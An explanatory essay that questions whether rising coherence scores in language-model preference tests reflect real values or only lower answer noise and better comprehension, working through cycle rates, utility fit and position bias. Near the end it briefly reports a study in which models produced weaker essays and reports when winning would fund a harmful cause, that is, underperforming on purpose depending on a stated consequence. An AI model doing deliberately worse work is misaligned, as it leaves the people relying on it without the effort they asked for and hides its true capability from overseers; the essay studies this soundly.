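# Do Language Models Have More Coherent Values, or Are They Just Better at Answering? Capability, Low Output Entropy and Comprehension as Confounds

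## How answer noise alone changes cycle rates and utility fit

Tests of whether a language model has coherent values usually rest on forced choices. A researcher shows the model two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the model must answer A or B. Two scores summarise thousands of these answers. The cycle rate is the share of triples of options in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Utility model accuracy is the share of held-out choices that a fitted set of utilities, one for each option, predicts correctly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that the cycle rate falls and the accuracy rises as models become more capable, and took this as a sign that value systems emerge with scale.

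Cycle rate and utility fit both depend on whether the model has a stable ranking of the options and on how reliably a single answer follows that ranking. A change in reliability alone can change both scores a lot, and simple arithmetic is enough to show how much.

### Cycles from a ranking that never changes

Take three options with a true order, a above b above c, and a model whose ranking of them never moves. On each pair the model answers against its own ranking with probability $e$, independently of the other two pairs. Three answers can form eight patterns, and only two of the eight are circles. One circle arises when the model gets a–b and b–c right but a–c wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2e$. The other arises when it gets a–b and b–c wrong but a–c right, with probability $e^2(1-e)$. The cycle rate is the sum:

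$$(1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)\,[(1-e)+e] = e(1-e).$$

At $e = 0.5$, where every answer is a coin toss, this gives 25%. At $e = 0.1$ it gives 9%, and at $e = 0.01$ just under 1%. So a fall in the cycle rate from 9% to 1% needs no change in what the model ranks above what. It is enough that the model contradicts itself on one pair in a hundred where it used to do so on one pair in ten. (Most contradictions leave no trace in this score, incidentally. A model that gets all three pairs wrong produces the ranking upside down, without any cycle.)

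The equal error rate is a simplification. In a random utility model, where each option's value fluctuates and the higher value at that moment wins, distant options are harder to confuse than close ones. Suppose a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, with normally distributed noise of the same size on every option. Then a beats c about 85% of the time, and the cycle rate comes to 14.9%, where an equal error rate of 0.3 would have given 21%. The general formula for independent answers appears in Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, a paper on the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's beliefs and preferences. Write $p$ for the probability of choosing a over b, $q$ for b over c, and $r$ for c over a. The cycle rate is then

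$$pqr + (1-p)(1-q)(1-r),$$

which reduces to $e(1-e)$ when the three error rates are the same.

Errors are concentrated among options that are close in value, so cycles decline faster than errors do as noise falls. Once noise is small compared with the spread of a long list of options, halving it roughly halves the share of pairs that the model can confuse. A cycle needs three options that are all close together, and the share of such triples falls to about a quarter. A plot of the cycle rate on a logarithmic scale, which Mazeika and colleagues use, will therefore show a steep decline even when reliability improves only modestly.

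GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave its favoured answer 90.3% of the time on an average pair. If the remaining 9.7% were spread evenly over all pairs, single answers would form cycles in 8.8% of triples. The study reports a base-10 log probability of −1.61 for a cycle, or about 2.5%. This lower rate is consistent with errors concentrated in near-ties, although the way the study combined repeated answers may also have contributed.

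The cycle rate also depends on how the triples are chosen. Mazeika and colleagues draw theirs at random from the comparisons they collected, so many contain an option that is plainly better or worse than the other two. Nutter and colleagues draw triples that are consecutive in the fitted ranking, where the three options nearly tie and noise has its largest effect. The two studies' cycle rates are therefore hardly comparable.

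### What twenty samples per question do

The calculation so far assumed one answer per pair. Mazeika and colleagues put each question to the model 20 times, ten in each order of the two options, and record the proportions. A researcher can compute a cycle rate from these data in two ways. The first is to insert the three estimated proportions into the formula above, which on average gives the single-answer rate because the estimates are independent and unbiased. The second is to take the majority answer on each pair and count cycles among the majorities, which suppresses noise, often drastically.

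Suppose a model picks the higher-ranked option with probability 0.7 on every pair. With one draw per pair, 30% of answers contradict the ranking and the cycle rate is 21%. With 20 draws, the majority favors the lower-ranked option if the higher-ranked one wins nine times or fewer, which has probability 1.7%. A 10–10 tie has probability 3.1%, and if a coin toss settles ties, half of that counts as error. The total error is 3.3%, and the cycle rate falls to $0.033 \times 0.967$, or about 3%. The table gives results for other choice probabilities.

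| True choice probability | Cycle rate, one draw | Majority of 20 is wrong | Cycle rate, majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.9 | 9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The last column drops almost a hundredfold between 0.6 and 0.8. If two models have the same ranking but one follows it 60% of the time and the other 80%, a majority-based cycle score would make the first look very inconsistent and the second almost perfectly consistent. With single draws, their cycle rates would be 24% and 16%.

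Sampling also leaves a mark on a model that has no preferences whatever. *Utility Engineering* measures average confidence, meaning the share of answers that went to the more popular option, averaged over pairs. Decisiveness is the same quantity on another scale: twice the confidence, minus one. A fair coin should in principle score 50% confidence. In a finite sample it hardly ever splits evenly, though, and the score counts every imbalance as confidence, whichever way it leans. If $k$ of the 20 answers go to the first option, the confidence on that pair is

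$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|k-10|}{20}.$$

If a fair coin is tossed $n$ times, with $n$ even, the number of heads differs from $n/2$ by an average of $\frac{n}{2}\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$. With $n = 20$ that is $10 \times 184{,}756/1{,}048{,}576$, or 1.76. Dividing by 20 gives 0.088, and adding this to 0.5 gives an expected confidence of 58.8%. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a coin-flipping model and got 58.7%. This floor, the confidence that random answers produce, falls with more samples, from 62.3% at ten tosses per pair to 54.0% at a hundred. Nutter and colleagues remove it by reading the language model's answer probabilities directly.

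The same simulated coin reached a utility model accuracy of 50.3% and a log cycle probability of −0.484, against 92.0% and −1.61 for GPT-4o. The coin's accuracy is as expected, but its log cycle probability corresponds to a cycle rate of 33%, and a coin should cycle in 25% of triples. Ties may be the cause, since a fair coin ties on 17.6% of pairs at 20 tosses per pair. Settling ties at random gives a cycle rate of 25%, while counting a tie as a preference in both directions gives about 40%. The discrepancy doesn't affect GPT-4o's lead over the coin, but it is a reason not to put much weight on small differences in cycle rates.

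A more serious limitation is that the coin has no ranking to follow. Mazeika and colleagues use it to show that their scores separate structured answers from random ones, and the scores do that very clearly. But the rival explanation for the trend across models is that small models may follow a ranking unreliably and large ones reliably. The relevant comparison would be with a model that has a ranking but answers with a lot of noise.

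Some models always answer "A" (or always "B") to certain questions, regardless of the order of the options. The answer to each prompt is then perfectly predictable, so output entropy, the spread of a model's answers to the same prompt, is zero. But averaging over the two orders gives an exact 10–10 split between the options and a confidence of 50%, which is lower than the coin's. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference. Whether or not they are right, a model can have low average confidence with no randomness in its answers.

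### The ceiling that noise puts on utility fit

Noise affects utility model accuracy more simply. Even if the fitting procedure recovers the language model's ranking perfectly, it will mispredict every held-out pair whose recorded answer contradicts that ranking, so its expected accuracy is one minus the error rate of the recorded answers. If the language model picks the higher-ranked option with probability 0.7 on every pair, the same ranking gives a ceiling of 70% with one answer per pair and 96.7% with the majority of 20 answers.

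The studies do apply such a majority rule. Mazeika and colleagues convert each held-out proportion into a hard label before computing accuracy, so a pair that split 11 to 9 counts as much as one that split 20 to 0. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from near-ties. When the true choice probability is 0.55, the majority of 20 draws favors the less likely option about a third of the time, and no utility function can predict these reversals.

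How much this lowers the overall score depends on how many near-ties the test set contains. *Utility Engineering* uses 500 outcomes and 8,965 compared pairs, or about 36 comparisons per outcome. It picks training pairs adaptively, favouring those with close fitted utilities, but tests on random pairs. Random pairs from a varied list are often lopsided (a ceramic mug against 5,000 dollars, say), and a fairly noisy model will get those right. The same model would have lower accuracy on a list of similar outcomes.

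Other researchers have used the same scores, which still depend on answer noise. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compares 144 education scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, measures coherence as accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and tests transitivity by counting cycles in randomly sampled triples. High accuracy and few cycles are evidence that a ranking lies behind the answers. If another model scored lower on the same scenarios, the scores alone would not show whether it had a less orderly ranking or the same ranking with noisier answers.

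### Why choices cannot tell a strong preference from low noise

More data would not fix this, because the ambiguity is built into random utility models. In these models, the probability of choosing x over y depends on the difference between their utilities divided by the size of the noise. Doubling every utility and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so only the ratio can be estimated from choices.

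Language models make the point unusually concrete, since part of their noise comes from a dial. A model assigns each possible next token a raw score, its logit, and then samples a token with a probability that depends on the logit divided by the temperature $\tau$. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is exactly equivalent to a random utility model,

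$$U_i = u_i + \tau\epsilon_i,$$

in which $u_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is a random shock from the Gumbel distribution, the one that economists' standard logit model of choice assumes. They then write the logit as an underlying utility $V_i$ times a factor $\kappa$, plus a constant that cancels out in any comparison. From sampled answers, a researcher can estimate only $\kappa/\tau$.

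Suppose a model assigns three options utilities of 2, 1 and 0, measured in logits. At temperature 1, it picks the better of two neighbouring options 73% of the time, and if each pair is asked once, the answers form a cycle 12.7% of the time. The cycle rate falls to 2.8% at temperature 0.5 and 0.06% at 0.25. Doubling the utilities to 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1 also lowers it to 2.8%. No statistic computed from the answers can distinguish this model from the one at temperature 0.5, because the two have identical choice probabilities on every question.

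A researcher who sets the temperature knows $\tau$ and can divide it out to recover $\kappa$, but $\kappa$ is itself ambiguous. A large $\kappa$ could mean that the model strongly prefers one option to the other, or that training sharpened all its answers regardless of content. This ambiguity matters less in Buchanan and Foster's experiments, where models choose between financial portfolios, than it does for a list that mixes kayaks with carbon taxes and so has no common unit. For portfolios, expected return supplies the unit, so $\kappa$ means logits per unit of return. The quantity they want to measure, the model's aversion to risk, is a ratio of two coefficients, so the scale cancels.

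The same problem arises in economics and marketing, where Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out that the unit of the utility scale in choice models is inversely related to the variance of the error, which researchers did not generally recognise. If two groups of shoppers have identical tastes but one chooses less erratically, that group's coefficients can all be larger by a common factor. Competence seems to be one source of such differences, since people who regard themselves as experts choose personal computers with less error. Lower error alone does not show that experts have more coherent values than novices, and the same caution applies when comparing language models.

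One score now in use for language models is especially exposed to the scale problem. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, introduced μ-decisiveness as a measure of preference coherence that runs from 0 to 1. Nutter and colleagues give the details. They collect 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and fit a Thurstonian model, in which each option's value follows a normal distribution, with every variance fixed at one. Then they average the distance from 50–50 over all 124,750 pairs:

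$$\mu\text{-decisiveness} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{P}} \left|\,2P(x \succ y) - 1\,\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs and $P(x \succ y)$ is the fitted probability of choosing x over y.

Fixing the variance is legitimate because something has to set the scale, but any difference in noise between models then shows up as a difference in the spread of their fitted utilities. If those utilities are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, the statistic is about $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(s)$, where $s$ is the ratio of spread to noise. This expression doesn't depend on the ranking, so reversing a model's whole ranking would leave its score unchanged, while enough added noise could remove most of the score even if the ranking stayed the same.

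Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on synthetic documents, and its μ-decisiveness fell from 65.3% to 33.4%. Under the normal approximation, $s$ fell from about 1.65 to 0.58. The same drop would occur if the ranking stayed the same and the answers became nearly three times as noisy. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, μ-decisiveness fell from 84.8% to 41.6%, which corresponds to noise more than five times as large. The paper describes these drops as a loss of preference coherence. That may be true, but μ-decisiveness would fall in the same way if the fine-tuning had only made the answers less certain.

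As one sanity check, Arcadia Alignment reports that the measure rises with capability across ordinary models, though not steadily among the strongest ones. This pattern would appear if coherence grew with capability or if answers merely became less noisy, so the check cannot distinguish between the two.

A robustness test in *Utility Engineering* has a similar limitation. Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found that the fitted mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across settings. A correlation ignores scale, so utilities that all shrank by half would still correlate perfectly with the originals. The test is good evidence that temperature barely changes the relative positions of the options, but confidence and cycle rates could still have changed substantially.

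### What low noise cannot do

The argument so far depends on the model having an underlying ranking. If it doesn't have one, the noise objection is much weaker, because removing noise from disorderly preferences only makes the disorder easier to see.

A model could have an arbitrary but fixed preference for each pair of options, as if it looked up every answer in a book that someone had filled in by tossing a coin once for each pair. It would pick the same option every time, whichever order the options came in, so its output entropy would be zero and its average confidence 100%. But any three options would still have eight equally likely patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so the cycle rate would be 25%, the same as for a model that tosses a new coin for every answer. Utilities fitted to some of the pairs would predict the others with about 50% accuracy. Taking the majority of 20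 samples or lowering the temperature would change none of this, because the model already gives the same answer every time.

A large set of arbitrary answers is also unlikely to line up by luck. Of all the ways to settle every pair among $n$ options, the fraction free of cycles is $n!/2^{n(n-1)/2}$, which is three quarters for three options, 12% for five and about one in ten million for ten. Mazeika and colleagues likewise argue that random comparisons are extremely unlikely to give a good fit. They also note that larger models are more decisive, but that decisive answers could still be random arrangements. Their accuracy and cycle scores rule out that possibility for the large models. GPT-4o's 92% accuracy on held-out pairs requires some kind of order in its answers, which lower entropy alone could not have produced.

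The fitted μ-decisiveness score also has some of this protection. The book of arbitrary answers would get a perfect 1 for raw decisiveness. But no utilities explain such answers, so a Thurstonian fit pulls its predicted probabilities towards the middle. With 50 comparisons per item, as in Nutter and colleagues' design, a rough calculation puts the fitted score near 0.16, all of it due to some items winning more comparisons by chance.

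Some measures of coherence get worse as noise falls. Buchanan and Foster define a reflexivity index, which checks whether a model gives two labels the same probability when both stand for the same portfolio. For a gap of $\Delta$ between the two logits at temperature $\tau$, the index is $2/(1+e^{|\Delta|/\tau})$, and a perfect score is 1. A slight bias of half a logit towards one label scores 0.76 at temperature 1 but 0.24 at temperature 0.25, because the higher temperature hides more of the bias. Results like this count against the claim that low entropy makes everything look more coherent.

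Their transitivity index avoids the problem. It uses only which option in each pair has the higher logit, and dividing both logits by a temperature doesn't change which is higher. It also counts only triples in which the first two comparisons form a chain, so a model that answered arbitrarily would score 50%. The twelve models they tested scored at or near 100%. Sampling noise cannot have influenced that result for open-weight models, because their logits can be read directly. For proprietary models, the probabilities have to be estimated from repeated answers, which adds a little noise when a model is nearly indifferent. The task is also narrow, with two numbers describing each option, so success on it may not carry over to lists of unrelated world events.

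The noise objection therefore casts doubt on the trend with model size. Large models have a ranking behind their answers, but small models may either lack one or have one that noise obscures. Taking more samples would help show which. If a model follows its ranking 60% of the time, its majority answers form cycles in 15% of triples with 20 draws per comparison, in about 2% with 100, and in almost none with several hundred. If the model's settled answers are themselves circular, the rate levels off above zero however many samples one takes. Mazeika and colleagues report that taking more than ten samples per ordering of the options barely changes the fitted utilities, but this does not address the cycle rates of the weakest models. Another option is to adjust one model's randomness to match another's.

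A cycle rate that stays above zero would still need interpretation, because a model can make the same mistake every time. For instance, an unusual phrase in one option might mislead it whenever that option is paired with a particular alternative. If such fixed mistakes affect one pair in ten, independently of each other, the formula $e(1-e)$ still gives a cycle rate of 9%, but output entropy is now zero and averaging repeated answers can't lower the rate. The arbitrary book is the extreme case, with $e = 0.5$.

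A consistent order also doesn't by itself show that a model's choices reflect values. A model that always picks the option with the longer text never produces a cycle, ignoring ties, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. A utility function equal to the character count fits its choices perfectly. The same is true of any rule that scores each option independently and picks the higher score, whether the score tracks human welfare or the number of vowels. The table compares the length rule with the other artificial answerers, using 20 samples per pair.

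| Artificial answerer | Average confidence | Cycle rate | Attainable utility model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fresh coin each time | 58.8% | 25% | 50% |
| Follows a ranking 70% of the time | 70% | 21% by single draws, 3% by majority | 97% |
| Gives fixed but arbitrary answers | 100% | 25% | about 50% |
| Picks the longer text | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The agent that counts characters scores as the most coherent in the table. Mazeika and colleagues use "utility" in the technical sense of a numerical representation of whatever preferences an agent has. The length rule has a utility function in that sense, but it would be a stretch to call it a value system. Several of their robustness checks would also fail to expose the rule, because changing the option labels or capitalisation leaves the lengths of the options essentially unchanged.

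The content of particular choices does count against a rule of this kind. In an example from the same paper, GPT-4o prefers a car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car, whichever option comes first. "You receive $1,000." is one character longer than "You receive a car.", so a model that picked the longer option would have taken the money both times.

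## Comprehension: how better understanding of the question raises the scores

GPT-4o could rank a car between $1,000 and $10,000 only because it had some idea of what cars cost. A model without that knowledge might answer haphazardly no matter how much it valued money or cars. Nearly every item in a preference test depends on such knowledge, and larger models have more of it, so their answers should become more orderly with size even if their values stay the same.

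### What one answer requires

In their prompt, Mazeika and colleagues present two options as observations about the world and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

The model first has to understand both outcomes. "You receive a horse" is easy, but judging whether a 2% rise in interest rates is welcome requires working out its consequences. Some outcomes also contain quantities, such as ten terabytes of storage or six hours of editing. The model must then assume a background state of the world, because the prompt gives none. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on the observation that it has been. The prompt also doesn't specify whether the rejected outcome fails to happen. Finally, the model has to compare the two outcomes and answer with the letter of the one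 it prefers. The smallest models in the study, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, could go wrong at any of these steps.

A model that fails at the last step may still have a ranking. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a base model, trained only to predict text, that cannot answer a test in the required format, but whose probabilities for different completions still show the relevant ability. Larger models do not always follow the format better. Buchanan and Foster measured how much probability models assigned to the permitted letters. Most assigned nearly all of it, but Llama-3.1-8B assigned 90% and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B only 76%.

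Studies of model preferences usually assume that the model understands the question. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and argues that frontier models have the necessary semantic competence, despite some sensitivity to paraphrase. That seems fair, but the trend with model size begins with smaller models, for which the argument is much weaker.

### Misunderstanding as a coin toss

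Suppose a model understands a question with probability $c$ and then follows its ranking, and otherwise tosses a coin. Half the tosses land on the right answer anyway, so the error rate is $e = (1-c)/2$. Substituting this into the earlier formula $e(1-e)$ gives

$$\text{cycle rate} = \frac{1-c^2}{4}.$$

When $c$ rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the cycle rate falls from 9% to about 1%. The highest accuracy that a utility model can reach on single answers, $(1+c)/2$, rises from 90% to 99%.

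Repeated sampling removes nearly all of these cycles if they come from random lapses, because the majority of 20 answers will nearly always be right. It doesn't help if the model always misunderstands a particular pair, since all 20 answers are then random and so is their majority. The model may also fail to understand a single option. If this is true of one option in ten, and the model guesses whenever such an option appears, any triple that contains one forms a cycle a quarter of the time. The overall rate is then $(1-0.9^3)/4$, or 6.8%.

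| Kind of misunderstanding | Cycle rate, one answer | Cycle rate, majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in five is a guess, on any pair | 9% | under 0.001% |
| The model always guesses on one pair in five | 9% | 9% |
| The model always guesses when it meets one option in ten | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| The model misreads some options, always in the same way | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, a model that consistently treats ten terabytes as a trivial amount will rank the storage account too low, but it will do so against every other option and never produce a cycle. Poor comprehension lowers coherence only when it is inconsistent, so it can explain why coherence rises with model size only if small models misunderstand inconsistently. That seems likely but needs evidence.

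Few researchers run comprehension checks alongside their preference questions. Buchanan and Foster did, using pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. Seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters chose the better portfolio every time across 1,260 such pairs, each presented in both orders. If they had guessed on one question in fifty, their choices should have differed between the two orders on about 25 pairs. For these models and options, $c$ is practically 1. But a portfolio described by two numbers is easier to understand than a carbon tax, and the check did not include one-billion-parameter models, whose comprehension is most in doubt.

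A newer set of fits also suggests that comprehension stops mattering at some point. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven recent models to choose between policies and between numbers of lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. Utility model accuracy averaged 94.4%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%, about the same as the 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger. Accuracy ranged from 92.1% for the policies to 98.6% for the religions. The policies take more reading, but they may also be closer together in value.

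### Tests that take skill as well as preference

In addition to their evidence from cycles and utility fit, Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models treat gambles, means and ends more like a rational agent would. They plot these results against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of school and professional knowledge.

One test uses lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent with the expected utility property values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The researchers obtain the lottery's utility from forced choices, as they do for any other option, and measure how far it is from that average. This gap correlates at −87.4% with MMLU scores, which is stronger than the 75.6% correlation they report for utility model accuracy.

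Better reading of probabilities would make the error fall as models get larger. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 1 and −1, and a lottery gives a 90% chance of the better one. Its expected utility is 0.8. A model that registers both outcomes but ignores the percentages would value the lottery at 0, an error of 0.8, and a model that adjusts halfway would still be off by 0.4, even though both models agree completely on how good the outcomes are. Comprehension does not guarantee a small error, though, since people who understand the odds often give small probabilities too much weight. The low error of the largest models is therefore evidence about their preferences, but the decline in error with size may only show that small models are bad with percentages.

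In a variant with implicit lotteries, the prompt describes an uncertain event, such as an upcoming election, and the model has to infer the odds. The error again shrinks as models get larger, and Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that large models do more than plug numbers into a formula. They probably do, but judging the odds of an election takes more knowledge than reading a percentage, so better comprehension would also produce this trend.

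The test for instrumental values, meaning values placed on something because of what it leads to, consists of 20 small Markov processes. Each has two starting states, two end states and fixed probabilities of moving from each starting state to each end state. In one of them, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. He is promoted 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, then working hard should be worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and not working hard $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. The researchers look for the end-state rewards that best fit the model's utilities to this pattern, and call the remaining misfit the instrumentality loss. This loss has a correlation of −55.6% with MMLU. With unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the loss is much higher and the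 correlation is 13.4%.

The unrealistic version shows that a good fit isn't automatic. It does not show that the models reason from means to ends, because a cruder rule gives the same two results. A model could rate each sentence by how favourable it sounds. "Bob works hard" sounds better than "Bob does not work", and a promotion sounds better than burnout, so the ratings fit the realistic odds and clash with the reversed ones. Larger models would apply such a rule more reliably, and the loss would fall with size only under realistic odds. Scenarios in which an unpleasant step leads to a good result, like painful dental work that saves a tooth, would separate the rule from instrumental reasoning. (If the prompts had stated the reversed odds, the result would count against comprehension, since better readers should have adjusted to them. But the odds seem to enter only when the researchers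 fit the rewards.)

Mazeika and colleagues also used linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, on three Llama models. They trained each probe to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the activity that the outcome alone produces. They then used the predicted utilities to predict the model's choices. Accuracy was near chance for the 1-billion-parameter model, higher at 8 billion, and close to that of the fitted utilities at 70 billion.

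Better comprehension would also produce this result, partly because the probe's targets come from the model's own A/B answers. If the smallest model mostly guesses, its fitted utilities are mostly noise, and no probe could predict them well, even if the model's activations distinguished good outcomes from bad ones. A better test would train a probe on the small model's activations to predict the large model's utilities. Success would mean that the small model encodes the ranking but its answers don't reflect it.

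The same problem affects an experiment in which models answer in free text instead of choosing a letter. For questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the share of answers that match the model's highest-utility option rises with MMLU score (a correlation of 87.3%) and exceeds 60% for the largest models. But the utilities used to judge the answers again come from forced choices, and they are least reliable for the small models.

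### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

Position bias is the clearest sign that the content of the options did not determine a model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned to use it to express indifference. On pairs where neither option clearly wins, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". For example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $3,000, a price at which indifference is plausible.

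Their more general evidence is that averaging over both orders gives a much better utility fit across a wide range of models. They call this strong evidence for the indifference reading, but it is weaker than that, because averaging removes a position effect whatever its cause.

The model in the coin-toss example could instead answer "A" whenever it fails to understand. When its preferred option comes first, it would then pick that option every time. When its preferred option comes second, it would pick it only if it understands, which has probability $c$. The average over the two orders is $(1+c)/2$, the same as for the coin-tossing model. On a pair the model never understands, the average is 50-50, as it would be if the model were truly indifferent, so the fitted utilities don't show whether it was confused or indifferent.

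The kinds of pairs that show the bias are better evidence of its cause. Indifference should produce it when two options are nearly equal in value, and confusion should produce it when the question is hard to understand. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the model's own estimated utility function rated as equal. A trade-off is harder to judge than a clear improvement, so the rise from 0 to 14% could have either cause. But the trade-offs and the equal pairs require the same kind of reading, so closeness in value is the natural explanation for the rise from 14% to 42%.

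On the reflexivity test, which presents the same portfolio under both labels, most models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, put nearly all their probability on one letter even though the options were equally good. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B came much closer to an even split.

Confusion can also produce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on MMLU questions, with the correct answer always in the same one of four positions. The models still show a bias, which indifference between outcomes cannot explain because these questions have right answers. The bias is much smaller in larger models, and for almost all models it shrinks when the prompt adds "Let's think step by step".

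In the portfolio task, reasoning had the opposite effect. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before choosing, the first option's advantage in log-odds rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma-2-9B. It also grew for Ministral-3-8B, while Qwen3-8B switched to favouring the second option, more strongly than it had favoured the first. One possible explanation is that reasoning can help a model find an answer but can't give it a preference it lacks. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that reasoning models resisted position effects far better on factual material than on pairs judged by human preference.

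The idea of a learned convention for indifference has less support. A convention should be fairly steady, but Qwen3-8B was biased towards the first option on one selection of portfolio pairs and towards the second on another. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines how models choose between human-written and model-written texts, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in a second run of the same comparison on the same day.

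That analysis also shows how a position habit can hide a preference. When Llama-3.1-70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, its choice depended on position in 72% of the items. Where its choice depended on content, it picked the model-written text 83% of the time, but over all items it did so only 63% of the time. The 63% alone could reflect either a mild preference or a strong one that often doesn't affect the answer.

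An alternative to averaging is to estimate the bias. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Their utility model includes a separate term for position:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + \alpha),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the utilities of the tasks, and $\alpha$ is the advantage of the first position. This keeps the bias visible, but it assumes an equal push on every question, which the portfolio results contradict. For cycle rates, Wang and colleagues leave the bias in. They argue that choices which run in a circle are incoherent whether position or inconsistent utilities caused them. As a description of behaviour that is right. It doesn't tell us whether a small model lacks a ranking or fails to apply one, and for that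 a researcher would need to report the share of pairs that position decided, separately for easy and difficult questions.

### Why capable models come to agree

Capable models also have similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared 21 models and found that similarity rises substantially with scale. The spread between models of similar ability has a correlation of −97.6% with MMLU scores. They interpret this convergence as larger models adopting more similar value systems, and suggest that overlapping training data drives it.

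Models would converge somewhat as they grew if they all had the same ranking and the small ones expressed it badly. Suppose the shared ranking accounts for half the variance in small models' fitted utilities and 90% in large models'. Two small models would then correlate at 0.5 and two large ones at 0.9. Random lapses in comprehension are unlikely to explain such a low correlation between small models, though, because the study collected about 720 answers per outcome. Even if a model understood only one question in five and guessed on the rest, roughly 90% of the variance in its utilities, or slightly less, would still reflect its ranking. If small models disagree strongly, they must have persistent misunderstandings, no real ranking, or different preferences.

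If weak models held the same ranking as strong models but with more noise, a weak model should correlate better with a strong model (0.67 in the example) than with another weak one (0.5). But Wang and colleagues found that when models chose between occupational tasks, weak models tended to agree more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones. The weak models must therefore have something in common besides noise, which could be shared preferences or the same mistakes in reading the tasks.

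Even where large models agree, they may agree about what people usually call good. A model can know that most people would rather see poverty decline than an asteroid hit the Earth without having values of its own. Models can also produce rankings from what they know about other people. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The model could hardly have held all these values itself. Its ordinary answers might likewise describe a typical person, or the assistant it was trained to portray.

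The obvious test is to check how well people's ratings of the same outcomes, or even a simple sentiment score, predict the fitted utilities. No published study appears to have done this for the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. The paper's nearest result comes from a simulated citizen assembly, in which a larger Llama model voted as people with profiles from US census data. Before training on those votes, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority on 73.2% of test questions. That is well above chance, but language models produced both the votes and the answers.

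Wang and colleagues come closer to predicting preferences from rated features. They labelled questions on 15 dimensions and estimated how each one affected a model's willingness to answer. Obscenity had the largest effect, at −463 Elo points, so a model would choose an otherwise equal question over an obscene one about 93% of the time. Questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome lost 310 points, and those that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204. Ordinary manners and assistant training could explain much of this, but they don't obviously explain why models put real-estate tasks near the bottom, or why they prefer questions that elicit what they write when left to themselves. However, the models supplied the labels, and the study has no human baseline for the preferences.

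Human ratings would help most if researchers used them to find the part of the models' answers that the ratings don't predict. If capable models still agreed with one another after researchers subtracted the ratings, shared knowledge of human opinion could not fully explain the agreement. If the agreement vanished, it would be hard to tell whether the models shared values or just an understanding of what people approve of.

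A model that can identify which outcome people would call better may not work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt directly encouraged the models to do well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, so they were able to improve it. The models may not have believed the promise of funding. But when winning would fund a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work from a prompt with no sponsor, so the stated consequence did affect their writing, at least when it was one that safety training had probably taught them to avoid.

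## Preference tuning and low output entropy

Safety training is one part of the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their experiments, so their trend includes no models without this tuning. The tuning's best-known side effect is to make answers less varied. If this effect is stronger in more capable models, it could produce part of the rise in coherence scores without changing any model's rankings.

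### How tuning concentrates probability

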